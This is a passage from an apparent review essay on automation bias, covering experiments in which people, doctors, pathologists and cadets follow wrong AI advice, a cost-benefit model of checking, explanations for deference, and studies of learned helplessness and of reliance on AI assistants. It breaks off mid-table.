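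Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, and they count every wrong answer that people followed as an example. This seems too broad, because someone who had already thought of "10 cents" before the chatbot agreed with her made a mistake without giving up her own judgement. The researchers didn't record what people thought before they opened the chat, so they can't distinguish her from someone who copied the answer without reading the puzzle.

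The chatbot also made people more confident. When asked after the puzzles in the first experiment to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100, people with the chatbot averaged 77.0, compared with 65.3 for those without it. Accuracy rose much less, from 45.8% to about 51%, because the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, people rated each answer separately and were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

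### Did time limits, rewards or feedback help?

In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of their 485 participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. When people worked without the chatbot, the limit reduced their accuracy on a single puzzle from 46.9% to 32.6%. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%).

The average in this experiment combines people who used the chatbot with people who barely did. About a third of the participants consulted it once or never, and they did about equally well whether it was right or wrong. Among the rest, those without a time limit answered 80.0% of the puzzles correctly when the chatbot was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. These participants chose to use the chatbot, so they may also have differed from the others in other respects, but its answers largely determined theirs.

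In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer. They also found out immediately whether each answer was right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 57.7% of the time, compared with 80.0% for people without rewards or feedback. They followed its right answers slightly more often than people without rewards or feedback did.

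Shaw and Nave conclude that rewards and feedback together reduce cognitive surrender. People given both rejected more wrong answers, but they also became much better at solving puzzles alone. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 18.7 points, from 64.2% alone to 45.5%, compared with a drop of 11.7 points for people without rewards or feedback. The difference between these drops could easily be due to chance, because each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot. As a share of the right answers people would have given alone, the loss was 29% with rewards and feedback, 28% without them, and 31% in the first experiment.

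The rewards and feedback made people more accurate, but there is no sign that they reduced the harm from wrong advice, measured against having no chatbot. People who tried harder had more reason to reject a wrong answer, but they would also have got more answers right on their own, so wrong advice could mislead them on more questions. The researchers introduced the rewards and feedback together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

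### Doctors with training in AI

Doctors might be harder to mislead about diagnosis than most people are about reasoning puzzles, because they know their subject far better. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

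Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could use ordinary medical references and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors had access to recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes these errors as subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

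Three doctors scored the participants' diagnoses and reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. Scores averaged 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

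Those averages apparently cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the difference in first-choice diagnoses on the flawed cases was about 29 points, twice the overall difference. The equivalent difference in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, between a right chatbot and a wrong one, was 39.5 points. The doctors were probably less affected than the puzzle-solvers, but the two results are closer than the overall averages suggest.

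The 29 points shouldn't all count as harm, because the trial had no group without ChatGPT. Suppose a doctor would have missed a diagnosis on her own, and gets it right only when the recommendation is correct. She adds to the difference even though the flawed advice didn't change her answer from right to wrong. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, about 25 of the 39.5 points came from right answers helping people. The doctors' figure could divide similarly or quite differently.

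The trial also had no group of doctors who hadn't taken the AI course, so we can't tell whether the training helped. It is still good evidence that wrong advice can mislead doctors even after 20 hours of training.

### Pathologists and the pull of a number

The 7% automation bias rate in the tumour-cell experiment described earlier includes only cases where wrong AI advice overturned a right answer. Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have seen.

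An AI's estimate can anchor an expert without moving her answer across the 25% threshold that the researchers used to judge answers. Suppose she first estimates 50% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 20% and settles on 36%. Her estimate has dropped 14 points but is still above the threshold, so this doesn't count as automation bias. If the true figure is 30%, another expert's change of only three points, from 27% to 24%, does count.

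To measure the pull, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a formula to all 560 final estimates:

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

If two experts start from the same figure but one sees an AI estimate 20 points lower than the other does, the formula predicts that expert's final estimate will be about 9 points lower. Anchoring was therefore much more widespread than the 7% suggests. It wasn't always harmful, since without a time limit the experts' average error was 11.7 points with the AI and 13.6 without it.

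The experts made half of their estimates with a ten-second countdown. With the countdown, the weight they gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, but they changed 19 right answers to wrong ones after wrong advice in each condition. Those wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, though with so few cases this is weak evidence that hurrying makes the mistakes worse.

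The experts moved towards the AI's estimate even when it was worse than their own first one, though less than when it was better. Looking at the images a second time could explain some of the overall shift, but it is a poor explanation for moving towards a worse estimate.

### Cadets, the public and quiz players

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that people followed wrong advice much less often. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university.

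Each person decided whether ten aircraft were friendly or enemy, based on the shapes of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and a reminder of their first answer, which they could change. To measure automation bias, the researchers used only the five easier rounds, in which people could check the aircraft against a guide.

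Members of the public switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of these rounds, and cadets did so in 3.9%. Neither group switched significantly more often when the advice came from an AI than when it came from a human analyst. The researchers report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias.

The 9.0% and 3.9% appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the roughly half where the advice was right. In a separate analysis, Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other differences. The rates were about twice as high, at 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

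The 45% also needs correcting, but in the other direction. The cadets had 516 rounds with AI advice, so the advice was right in about 258. The researchers count 229 rejections, which would mean that cadets turned down almost nine out of ten correct recommendations. More likely, many cadets had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

We can make a rough correction using the practice rounds, in which cadets identified 77% of the aircraft and the public 52%. If their first answers in the easier rounds were equally accurate, cadets who started with a wrong answer would have rejected right advice about half the time, and those who started with a right answer would have switched to wrong advice about 10% of the time. For the public, the figures are about 80% and 35%. People had less time in these rounds than in practice, so their first answers were probably less accurate, and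 the true figures may be quite different. But these estimates still support the researchers' main point that both groups were more likely to stick with a wrong answer than to abandon a right one.

In a choice between two options, 52% is barely better than guessing. Many members of the public may have been unable to recognise the aircraft even with the guide, and it would be harsh to call them biased for swapping one guess for another. The comparison is also weak evidence that military training protects people. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and many people started using chatbots in between. They accept that they can't prove the training made the difference.

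Experts who were trying to win a game did better still. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes 24 question-answering matches in which 23 expert players teamed up with 16 AI agents. Players could hand a question to an AI without seeing its answer, or see its suggestion and decide whether to adopt it. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone. The researchers put over-reliance at 1.5% and under-reliance at 3.7%, or about 22 and 53 decisions if both are shares of the 1,440 decisions about suggestions.

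Players did much worse when an AI suggestion agreed with a wrong answer they already had in mind. In that situation, under-reliance was 60.7%. Presumably the player ignored a right answer from another AI on the team. An AI can therefore do harm by making people surer of a mistake, even if it doesn't change their answer. Researchers who count only switches from right to wrong would miss this harm, which may be part of what happened when Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave people the answer they were already tempted by.

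### How can 4% and 80% both be right?

The figures become easier to compare if we count the right answers that people lost because of wrong advice.

| | Rate the researchers reported | Right answers lost per 100 judgements where the AI was wrong | Right answers lost per 100 judgements with AI available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 79.8% | 14 | 7 |
| Kahn and colleagues, public | 9.0% | 18 | 9 |
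| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | 3.9% | 8 | 4 |
| Rosbach and colleagues, pathology experts | 7% | not reported | 7 |

Four percentages, from 80% down to 7%, describe the same people solving the same puzzles. When they asked the chatbot for an answer and it was wrong, they accepted it 80% of the time. They didn't always ask, so they followed the chatbot on 42% of the puzzles where it was wrong. Many of them would have been wrong anyway, so the chatbot made them miss the right answer on only 14% of those puzzles. The chatbot was wrong on half of the puzzles, so this is 7% of the total.

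The best figure depends on what someone wants to know. For a person who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot, the 80% is relevant because it is the chance that someone in her position accepts the answer. For an employer deciding whether to give staff a chatbot, the 14% is more relevant because it excludes mistakes staff would have made anyway. The final column is the least useful for prediction, since it depends on how often the researchers made the AI give wrong answers.

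The groups may also have differed in how prone they were to defer, even though the numbers in that column are similar. Following wrong advice lowers accuracy only when a person would otherwise have answered correctly, and the groups differed in how often they would have done so.

The reported rate is probably higher when people can choose whether to consult the AI, because they tend to ask for help when they are unsure and have the least reason to reject the answer. Shaw and Nave calculated their 80% only from cases where people chose to consult the AI. The cadets and the pathologists saw the AI's advice whether or not they wanted it, including on cases they found easy.

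People probably follow a wrong AI less often if they answer the question themselves first. The cadets had already committed to an answer, saw a reminder of it and had to change it to follow the AI. Shaw and Nave's participants could open the chat before thinking about the puzzle.

Difficulty also matters. An expert quiz player who knows the answer can dismiss a wrong suggestion immediately, while someone stuck on a puzzle has nothing to compare it with. The experiments differ in all of these ways at once, so we can't tell how much each contributes. Researchers could find out by giving several groups the same puzzles and changing one feature for each group, for example by making one group answer before opening the chat.

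### What about assistants that are seldom wrong?

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong about half the time. Assistants in daily use are now much more reliable than that on short questions with definite answers, which changes the balance of benefit and harm. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, accuracy rose by 25.2 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 14.3 when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way however reliable the chatbot was, it would improve their overall accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. If it was right 98% of the time, they would answer about 70% of the puzzles correctly, compared with 46% alone.

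Accepting a chatbot's answer to such a puzzle may therefore be reasonable, particularly for someone who knows from experience that chatbots usually get them right. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. Their results are more worrying as evidence about checking. Adding up the prices in the bat-and-ball puzzle to see whether they come to $1.10 takes only a few seconds, but most people who received a wrong answer either didn't make a check like this or didn't trust its result.

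People might check even less if the AI were more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If that also applies to chatbots, people who use a reliable one every day may accept more than 80% of its wrong answers, though it would give far fewer of them.

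Researchers plant errors because rare ones are hard to study. If the chatbot in the first experiment had been wrong 2% of the time, its 238 users would have had about 33 puzzles in total on which it was wrong, and would have consulted it on only about 18 of those, too few for a reliable estimate. But frequent errors, as in the cockpit simulator, give people more reason to check than in ordinary use, especially if they get feedback.

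Planted errors also differ from the ones that reliable assistants still make. An assistant that handles simple puzzles well is more likely to get an obscure fact wrong or make a mistake in a long document. Those errors take more time and knowledge to check, so people would probably catch fewer of them than they caught in the laboratory. On the other hand, someone using an assistant at work often knows the subject, has more than 20 cents at stake and can come back to the answer the next day.

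Almost all of these results are about commission errors. Kahn and colleagues point out that their design couldn't detect omission errors, because participants always saw a recommendation before they could change an answer. Shaw and Nave's chatbot answered whatever puzzle people asked it about. In daily use, an assistant may summarise a contract accurately but leave out a crucial clause. Someone who reads only the summary has no wrong statement to reject, and none of the rates in the table count such omissions.

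## Why do people defer, and who defers most?

People may accept a wrong answer from an assistant because they are busy with something else, because they assume the software knows better, or because they decide that checking isn't worth the time. That decision may be right, so we can't say that people check too little without some idea of how much checking would be enough.

### When is checking worth the trouble?

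Suppose a bookkeeper uses an assistant that prepares invoices. Let p be the chance that an invoice contains an error, d the chance that she finds the error if she checks, L the loss if the error goes out, and c the cost of checking. A check saves p × d × L on average, so it is worth doing when:

p × d × L > c

If 2% of the invoices an assistant prepares contain an error, an employee who checks them would find 80% of the errors, and each error that goes out costs £500, then checking an invoice saves 0.02 × 0.8 × £500 = £8 on average. Checking takes £3 of her time, so she should check every invoice. If the company then buys an assistant that makes errors in only 0.5% of invoices, checking saves £2 per invoice, which is less than her time costs, and she is right to stop checking routinely.

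Over 1,000 invoices, the better assistant makes five errors, which cost £2,500 if she checks nothing. Checking everything would cost £3,500, made up of £3,000 in time and £500 for the one error she would still miss. Accepting the five errors is cheaper, so it isn't automation bias. With the older assistant, checking nothing would cost £10,000 and checking everything £5,000. If she still checks nothing, automation bias by this standard accounts for the £5,000 difference, not the whole cost of the 20 errors she accepts. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued similarly in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that nobody can call an operator complacent without working out how often he ought to look.

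These are averages, and the bookkeeper often knows more about a particular invoice. If a small café's bill comes to £40,000, the chance of an error is far above 0.5%, and she should check it whichever assistant she has. If she never checks, she also can't find out that p has risen, perhaps after a software update, so an occasional random check is worth more than the formula implies.

Checking can also do harm. If she wrongly "corrects" 1% of the good invoices, with the better assistant she would spoil about ten in every 1,000 and fix only four. If she gets out of practice, d falls, so a check is worth less even though the assistant hasn't improved.

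### Five explanations

The main explanations for automation bias can all be put in these terms.

| Explanation | Effect on the calculation | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Other tasks take people's attention | Checking costs more, because something else suffers | More errors when people do several things at once |
| People believe the machine knows better | They underestimate p | Less checking by people who trust the software, and more after they see it fail |
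| People save effort | They avoid c even when checking would pay | More acceptance when rejecting advice takes extra work |
| Responsibility feels shared | L feels smaller to the person deciding | Fewer errors when people must answer for the result |
| The output is fluent or humanlike | p seems lower than it is | Wrong advice is more persuasive in smooth prose or a warm voice |

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. This fits the cockpit simulator results only partly. If the students with the aid had neglected the gauges to concentrate on the joystick, their tracking should have improved, and it didn't. Competing tasks can't explain the letter experiment, because the strong writers misled by Word's checker had nothing else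 to do. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people may show the bias in single tasks when the output is hard to verify. But strong writers without the checker caught many of the same errors, so difficulty can't fully explain why those with it were misled.

Trust in the aid doesn't explain the simulator results well either. The students thought that nearly one in five of the aid's instructions was wrong, and Skitka reports that all of those who had the aid correctly recalled that the other instruments were accurate. But they answered after the simulation, so some may have trusted the aid more at the start.

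Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave belief a larger role in a later experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They attributed omission errors to reduced vigilance, but commission errors partly to failing to take other information into account and partly to believing that the aid had superior judgement. In the NASA report, by contrast, Skitka attributed commission errors to a failure to check.

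### Do people rely less on an AI after it fails?

If people rely on software because they believe it works well, they should rely on it less after seeing it make mistakes. Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) with 577 adults in the United States. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to write a prompt for the tool and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

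Participants bid less to use the tool when they had seen it fail five times rather than once, but only by six cents. If the tool did as well for them as in the demonstration, the chance to use it was worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. Bids were also low throughout, which looks more like under-reliance than over-reliance, though participants may have disliked the gamble or doubted their own prompts.

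The tool failed on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. AI systems often fail at things people find easy, and the researchers expected such failures to put people off more because they are more surprising. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, which was not a significant difference. Participants' general expectations of how useful AI would be fell slightly more after failures on simple diagrams, but this apparently didn't affect what they would pay.

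The pattern was easy to spot because participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty. An assistant's failures in ordinary use are more scattered, so people may take much longer to learn what it is bad at. Bids also measure willingness to use a tool, and someone can be keen to use an assistant but still check everything it produces.

### Do people accept more when rejecting takes work?

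According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), people's preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts automation bias. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, though the experiment's full results are less clear-cut.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure for one type of emission in one year, "according to the AI", and the worker had to say whether it was right. The researchers had in fact chosen the figures. Half the workers could reject a figure just by marking it incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

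The researchers scored the last seven tables, in which four of the AI's figures were wrong and three were right. Workers who had to enter a correction rejected fewer of the wrong figures, as the effort explanation predicts, but also fewer of the right ones. They were no less accurate overall, giving the correct answer 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the other group, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the workers' age, attitudes and other characteristics.

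Whether this matters depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a wrong figure in a published dataset does more harm than an unnecessary query about a correct one, the requirement did some damage even though accuracy did not fall.

Many of the errors were also hard to recognise. Workers caught 82% of errors such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or type of emission, but only 31% of errors that broke the rules for which figures counted. In the bookkeeper's terms, d ranged from about 0.8 down to 0.3. The rules were on every screen, but many workers probably didn't understand them well enough to apply them, and it would be hard to call that automation bias. The experiment also had no group without AI suggestions, so we can't tell how many of the mistakes the suggestions caused.

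Half of the workers saw three wrong figures at the start and half saw three right ones, but both groups treated the later figures similarly. This seems to conflict with the diagram experiment, in which failures lowered people's bids. But Anthis's team told participants about each failure, whereas these workers had to find the errors themselves, and any they missed couldn't lower their trust.

A bonus of 75p for the most accurate 10% of workers made no clear difference. This was a weak test of whether money makes people more careful, because the average worker could expect only 7.5p.

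### Are sceptics better at catching errors?

The same researchers had surveyed the workers' attitudes to AI a week before the task. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures. Sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

Bengio and colleagues present this too as a result from 2,784 people, but only 1,230 of them had taken the survey of attitudes. Too few of the people surveyed came back for the task, so Beck and colleagues filled the remaining places with workers they hadn't surveyed. The 1,230 are still a large group, but the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that make them careful.

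The task also suited sceptics, because the AI was wrong more than half the time. Suppose a sceptic's rejection rate is 10 percentage points higher than an enthusiast's for wrong figures and 5 points higher for right ones. When four figures in seven are wrong, the sceptic's accuracy is about 3.6 points higher than the enthusiast's. When only 2% are wrong, it is about 4.7 points lower. A company that chose sceptics to review a reliable assistant might therefore get more false alarms and worse results, unless missed errors did much more harm than unnecessary corrections.

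### Does accountability help?

An employee who skips a check saves her own time, but any resulting error may harm her employer or a customer. If she can say that the software recommended the decision, she may bear almost none of the loss herself. Holding her responsible for the result should give her more reason to check.

The evidence on whether accountability reduces automation bias is mixed. In the 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In the 1998 experiment, accountability had no significant effect on the professional pilots. But Mosier and colleagues found afterwards that pilots who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors.

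The difference may arise because airline pilots answer for their decisions every working day, so a researcher's instructions may add little to their sense of accountability. Students in an experiment start with much less at stake. The result for pilots who felt accountable is only a correlation, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel responsible. What people have to answer for presumably matters too, since an employer who holds staff to account mainly for speed gives them a reason to check less.

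In Skitka's simulator, two-person crews did about as well as students working alone. If sharing responsibility were a strong cause of automation bias, the crews should have done worse. But a second person should also have caught some errors, so the two effects may have cancelled out.

### Is wrong advice more convincing in a human voice?

A chatbot's wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones, so a reader who takes good writing as a sign of accuracy will sometimes believe wrong answers. A humanlike voice might have a similar effect. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read eight descriptions of patients and chose one of three diagnoses for each. They then heard a recommendation, supposedly from an AI, and chose again. The voice was expressive, with breaths and hesitations, for half of the cases, and flat and synthetic for the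 other half.

People changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the recommendation contradicted it, and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. Using a humanlike voice made no significant difference, even though people rated it warmer and more trustworthy than the other voice. They rated the two voices about equally competent, which may be why they followed them equally.

The estimate of the voice's effect on switching was very imprecise, so a fairly large effect is still possible. Participants also found both voices rather artificial, and the experiment provides no evidence about fluent text. The 45.7% figure doesn't measure over-reliance, because the researchers didn't treat any diagnosis as correct. Someone without medical training who picks one of three plausible diseases has little reason to prefer her own guess.

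People's confidence rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale when the recommendation matched their choice, and fell by less than a tenth of a point when it didn't.

### Experience and self-confidence

Experienced people often defer less. Rosbach and colleagues found that, among the experts who estimated tumour cells, those with more professional experience relied less on the AI. They also cite a 2005 study by Dreiseitl and Binder, in which less experienced doctors were more likely to change their diagnosis when software disagreed. But Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in both novices and experts, and concluded that training and instructions couldn't prevent it. These findings are compatible if expertise mainly raises d, the chance that a check finds an error, since that only helps experts who check.

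More confident people may rely on AI either less or more, depending on when researchers measure their confidence. The pathology experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI, while those who were more confident in their assisted estimates relied on it more. Confidence measured before people see the AI's advice reflects their own judgement, but confidence measured afterwards may come partly from the AI, as it did for people who heard a voice agree with their diagnosis.

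Lee and Moray (1992) suggest that people compare their trust in the automation with their confidence in themselves. This might explain why the simulator students followed an aid they thought was wrong nearly a fifth of the time. A student who had practised for ten minutes and wasn't sure she was reading the gauges correctly could have trusted her own judgment even less than she trusted the aid.

Deference may also differ by age. In the emissions task, people aged 35 or over let fewer wrong figures through than younger adults, although this too is a correlation among online workers.

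### Time pressure and workload

Studies conflict on whether time pressure makes people rely too much on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which people depended on automation more under time pressure and a 2022 study in which they depended on it less. In their own study, experts were not misled more often when hurried, though they gave the AI's number more weight. Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers were not misled more often when hurried either. But Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had 25 seconds disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often than people who had ten.

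A time limit makes it harder to check advice, but also harder to read it. People in a hurry may lean on advice they can take in at a glance, such as a percentage, and ignore advice they would have to study or ask for. This could explain some of the conflict between findings. To test this, researchers would need to give people the same advice in short and long forms, with and without a time limit.

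Having too many things to watch at once can cause trouble even without a deadline. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about competing tasks is strongest for this kind of monitoring. A nurse who follows six patients' screens may miss a change that doesn't set off an alarm, even if she isn't rushed and doubts the alarms.

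## Do people become helpless or less skilled when software acts for them?

Someone who accepts a software assistant's answers may still be able to do the work herself when she has to. But she might develop what psychologists call learned helplessness, and stop trying because experience has taught her that she can't control what happens. Or she might keep trying but find that she has lost the skill or never learned it.

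Surveys of computer users show a lot of frustration, but frustration is much milder than helplessness. Stronger evidence shows that people do worse, and sometimes give up more, just after losing an AI that has been giving them answers. We don't know whether this lasts.

### The original experiments

*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes how the idea of learned helplessness began. Two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania had given dogs a series of electric shocks, each paired with a tone. When these dogs later went into a box where they could end a shock by jumping over a small hurdle, most never learned to do it, though other dogs learned easily. Steven Maier and Martin Seligman, also students there, proposed that the previously shocked dogs had learned that nothing they did made any difference.

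Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, tested whether this happens to people, and whether it carries over from one kind of task to another. They ran four small experiments with 96 students in all. In one, the students heard an unpleasantly loud tone 45 times, under one of three conditions:

- **Controllable:** students could stop the tone by pressing a button four times.
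- **Uncontrollable:** the experimenters told students that they could stop the tone, but the button did nothing. Each tone lasted as long as it did for a matched student in the controllable group.
- **Comparison:** students heard the same tones, but the experimenters told them only to sit and listen.

Everyone then tried to solve 20 anagrams, such as BIATH for "habit". All of them had solutions, and the letters were always scrambled in the same order.

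Students from the uncontrollable group left more anagrams unsolved than students from either of the other groups. All three groups had heard the same noise, so tiredness or irritation from the noise can't explain the difference. The anagrams had nothing to do with buttons or tones, so the students had apparently carried something general from one task to the other.

In the other experiments, Hiroto and Seligman varied both the first and second tasks. Some students began with card puzzles that had no solution, because the experimenter said "correct" or "incorrect" on a fixed schedule whatever they chose. Some finished with a task in which they could stop a noise by moving a sliding knob. The researchers found helplessness in all four combinations of tasks.

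Each group had only eight students, though, and not every measure showed the effect. For example, students who had been unable to stop the tone weren't significantly slower to work out the anagrams' letter pattern. The researchers also replaced six students who failed to solve the solvable card puzzles, which left the group given solvable puzzles with better puzzle-solvers than average. But students given unsolvable puzzles also did worse than the comparison group, whose members had not been selected for ability.

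### How the theory changed

*Learned Helplessness in Humans* (Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale, 1978) identifies two faults in the theory of learned helplessness. The theory didn't distinguish problems that nobody can solve from those that one person can't solve but others can, and it didn't explain why helplessness is sometimes brief and limited and sometimes lasting and widespread.

In the revised theory, this depends on how people explain their lack of control. Suppose a man can't stop his word processor from numbering his paragraphs. If he blames a bug in the latest version, he will probably be just as willing to try the next program. If he decides he is hopeless with computers, an explanation that is internal, lasting and general, he may not bother with the next program.

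*Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* had already given some support to this idea. In that 1976 experiment, students who had worked on unsolvable problems did worse on later anagrams. But depressed students did much better when they blamed their failure on the difficulty of the problems instead of their own incompetence, so failure alone was apparently not enough to make people helpless.

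Maier and Seligman (2016) revisited the original explanation in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, drawing on later neuroscience. *Trauma-Informed Design of Supported Housing*, a review of research for designers, summarises the newer view that people and animals expect to have no control by default, and that when they detect control, brain circuits suppress the helpless response.

If that is right, people need to experience success through their own efforts, and software that does everything for them might deprive them of that even if it never fails. However, this stretches the research a long way, because the research is about shocks and other unpleasant events, whereas an assistant's help with a calculation is usually a relief.

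### What would a software study need to show?

To demonstrate the same effect with software, researchers could randomly divide people into three groups. The first would use a program that made unwanted changes they could reverse. The second would get the same changes at the same moments but be unable to reverse them. The third would see the changes without being told to deal with them. Everyone would then try to fix a solvable problem in a different program.

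If people in the second group gave up sooner than people in the other two, that would be good evidence of learned helplessness. Researchers should also ask people why they think they failed, since the revised theory predicts that those who blame themselves will be affected more widely.

Researchers would need the first group to separate lack of control from annoyance at the changes. They would also need the new task to separate helplessness from a sensible conclusion about one bad program, such as that a button that has never worked isn't worth clicking.

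### Frustration with ordinary computers

People have a lot of experience with software that goes wrong. For *Determining Causes and Severity of End-User Frustration* (2004), Ceaparu, Lazar and colleagues collected reports from 59 computing students and 52 people whom students observed, all of whom used a computer for at least an hour. The researchers estimated that people lost an average of 47% to 53% of that time, depending on the university and on whether they reported their own problems or were observed.

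These figures are probably too high. The instructions asked for at least three frustrating experiences, so people who had fewer had a reason to report trivial ones. One person claimed to have lost 600 minutes to a connection problem that lasted 20. Without the five people who reported the largest losses, the averages fell to between 38% and 44%.

Hertzum and Hornbæk (2023), in *Frustration*, dropped the requirement to report a minimum number of frustrations. They had 234 people, recruited online, log anything that frustrated them during an hour of normal computer use. Eighty-six reported nothing. On average, people lost between 11% and 20% of the hour. The range is wide because people entered more than an hour of lost time in 33 reports, partly because of trouble with the form. The lower figure counts only the minutes entered in these reports, while the higher one counts each report as a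 full hour.

Computers may have improved between the two studies, but the change in instructions makes it hard to say by how much. About 74% of the experiences in the earlier study had happened before, as had 84% of those in the later study for which people answered the question.

Hertzum and Hornbæk also sorted the 185 incidents by how they ended:

| Outcome | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Resolved, with no particular method mentioned | 29% |
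| Resolved by waiting | 15% |
| Resolved by repeating earlier steps | 14% |
| Resolved by taking another approach | 11% |
| Resolved with a worse result | 5% |
| Not resolved | 26% |

In some of the 48 unresolved incidents, people gave up. One person explained that the problem wasn't important enough to care about. In others, people meant to come back later, and the researchers didn't count the two separately. Unresolved incidents occurred about once every five hours of computer use, so people gave up less often than that.

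In the earlier study, people said they couldn't solve 16% of their problems. The rise to 26% doesn't show that users have become more helpless, because Ceaparu and colleagues put problems that people ignored or worked around, another 11%, in a separate category. Hertzum and Hornbæk would have counted at least some of the ignored ones as unresolved.

In the earlier study, the most common answer, given in 27% of cases, was that people knew how to solve the problem because it had happened before. Unlike Hiroto and Seligman's students, who had learned that there was no remedy, these people had learned one through repetition.

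People can know how to work around a software problem and still face it repeatedly. One of Hertzum and Hornbæk's participants had an email program that marked new messages as read before he had read them. He had learned to click on an older message each time, but would have preferred to fix the fault. He couldn't control the cause but could manage the consequences reasonably well, which is closer to accommodation than to helplessness. Another participant complained that autocorrect had changed words in an email, which most people know how to reverse.

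Before the session, Hertzum and Hornbæk asked people to rate how they felt about their ability to fix computer problems, from 1 (helpless) to 9 (confident). The median answer was 7. It was also 7 when people were asked if they would stick with a problem until they had solved it. These were experienced users, most of whom spent at least six hours a day at a computer. Anyone who had given up on computers would be unlikely to sign up for paid research online, so we can't estimate from this survey how many such people there are.

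Neither study compared people who had control with people who didn't, or gave them a new problem to solve afterwards. They are good evidence that computers repeatedly frustrate people in the same ways. Frustration might make some users helpless, but it might equally make them try harder.

### Taking the AI away

An AI assistant can reduce effort in a different way, because it usually succeeds. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people lose access to one. They recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three randomised experiments, each lasting about 13 to 15 minutes.

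In the first experiment, people worked on 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had no help, and the other had a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 beside each problem. The researchers had already given the chatbot each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the chatbot and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

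The second experiment used the same kind of problems, with some improvements described below. The third used reading questions in the style of the SAT, an American university admissions test, five before the chatbot disappeared and three after. The table compares people who had lost the chatbot with people who had never had it, on the final three problems. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

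| | Solved | Skipped | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (fractions) | 57% vs 73% | 20% vs 11% | 23% vs 16% |
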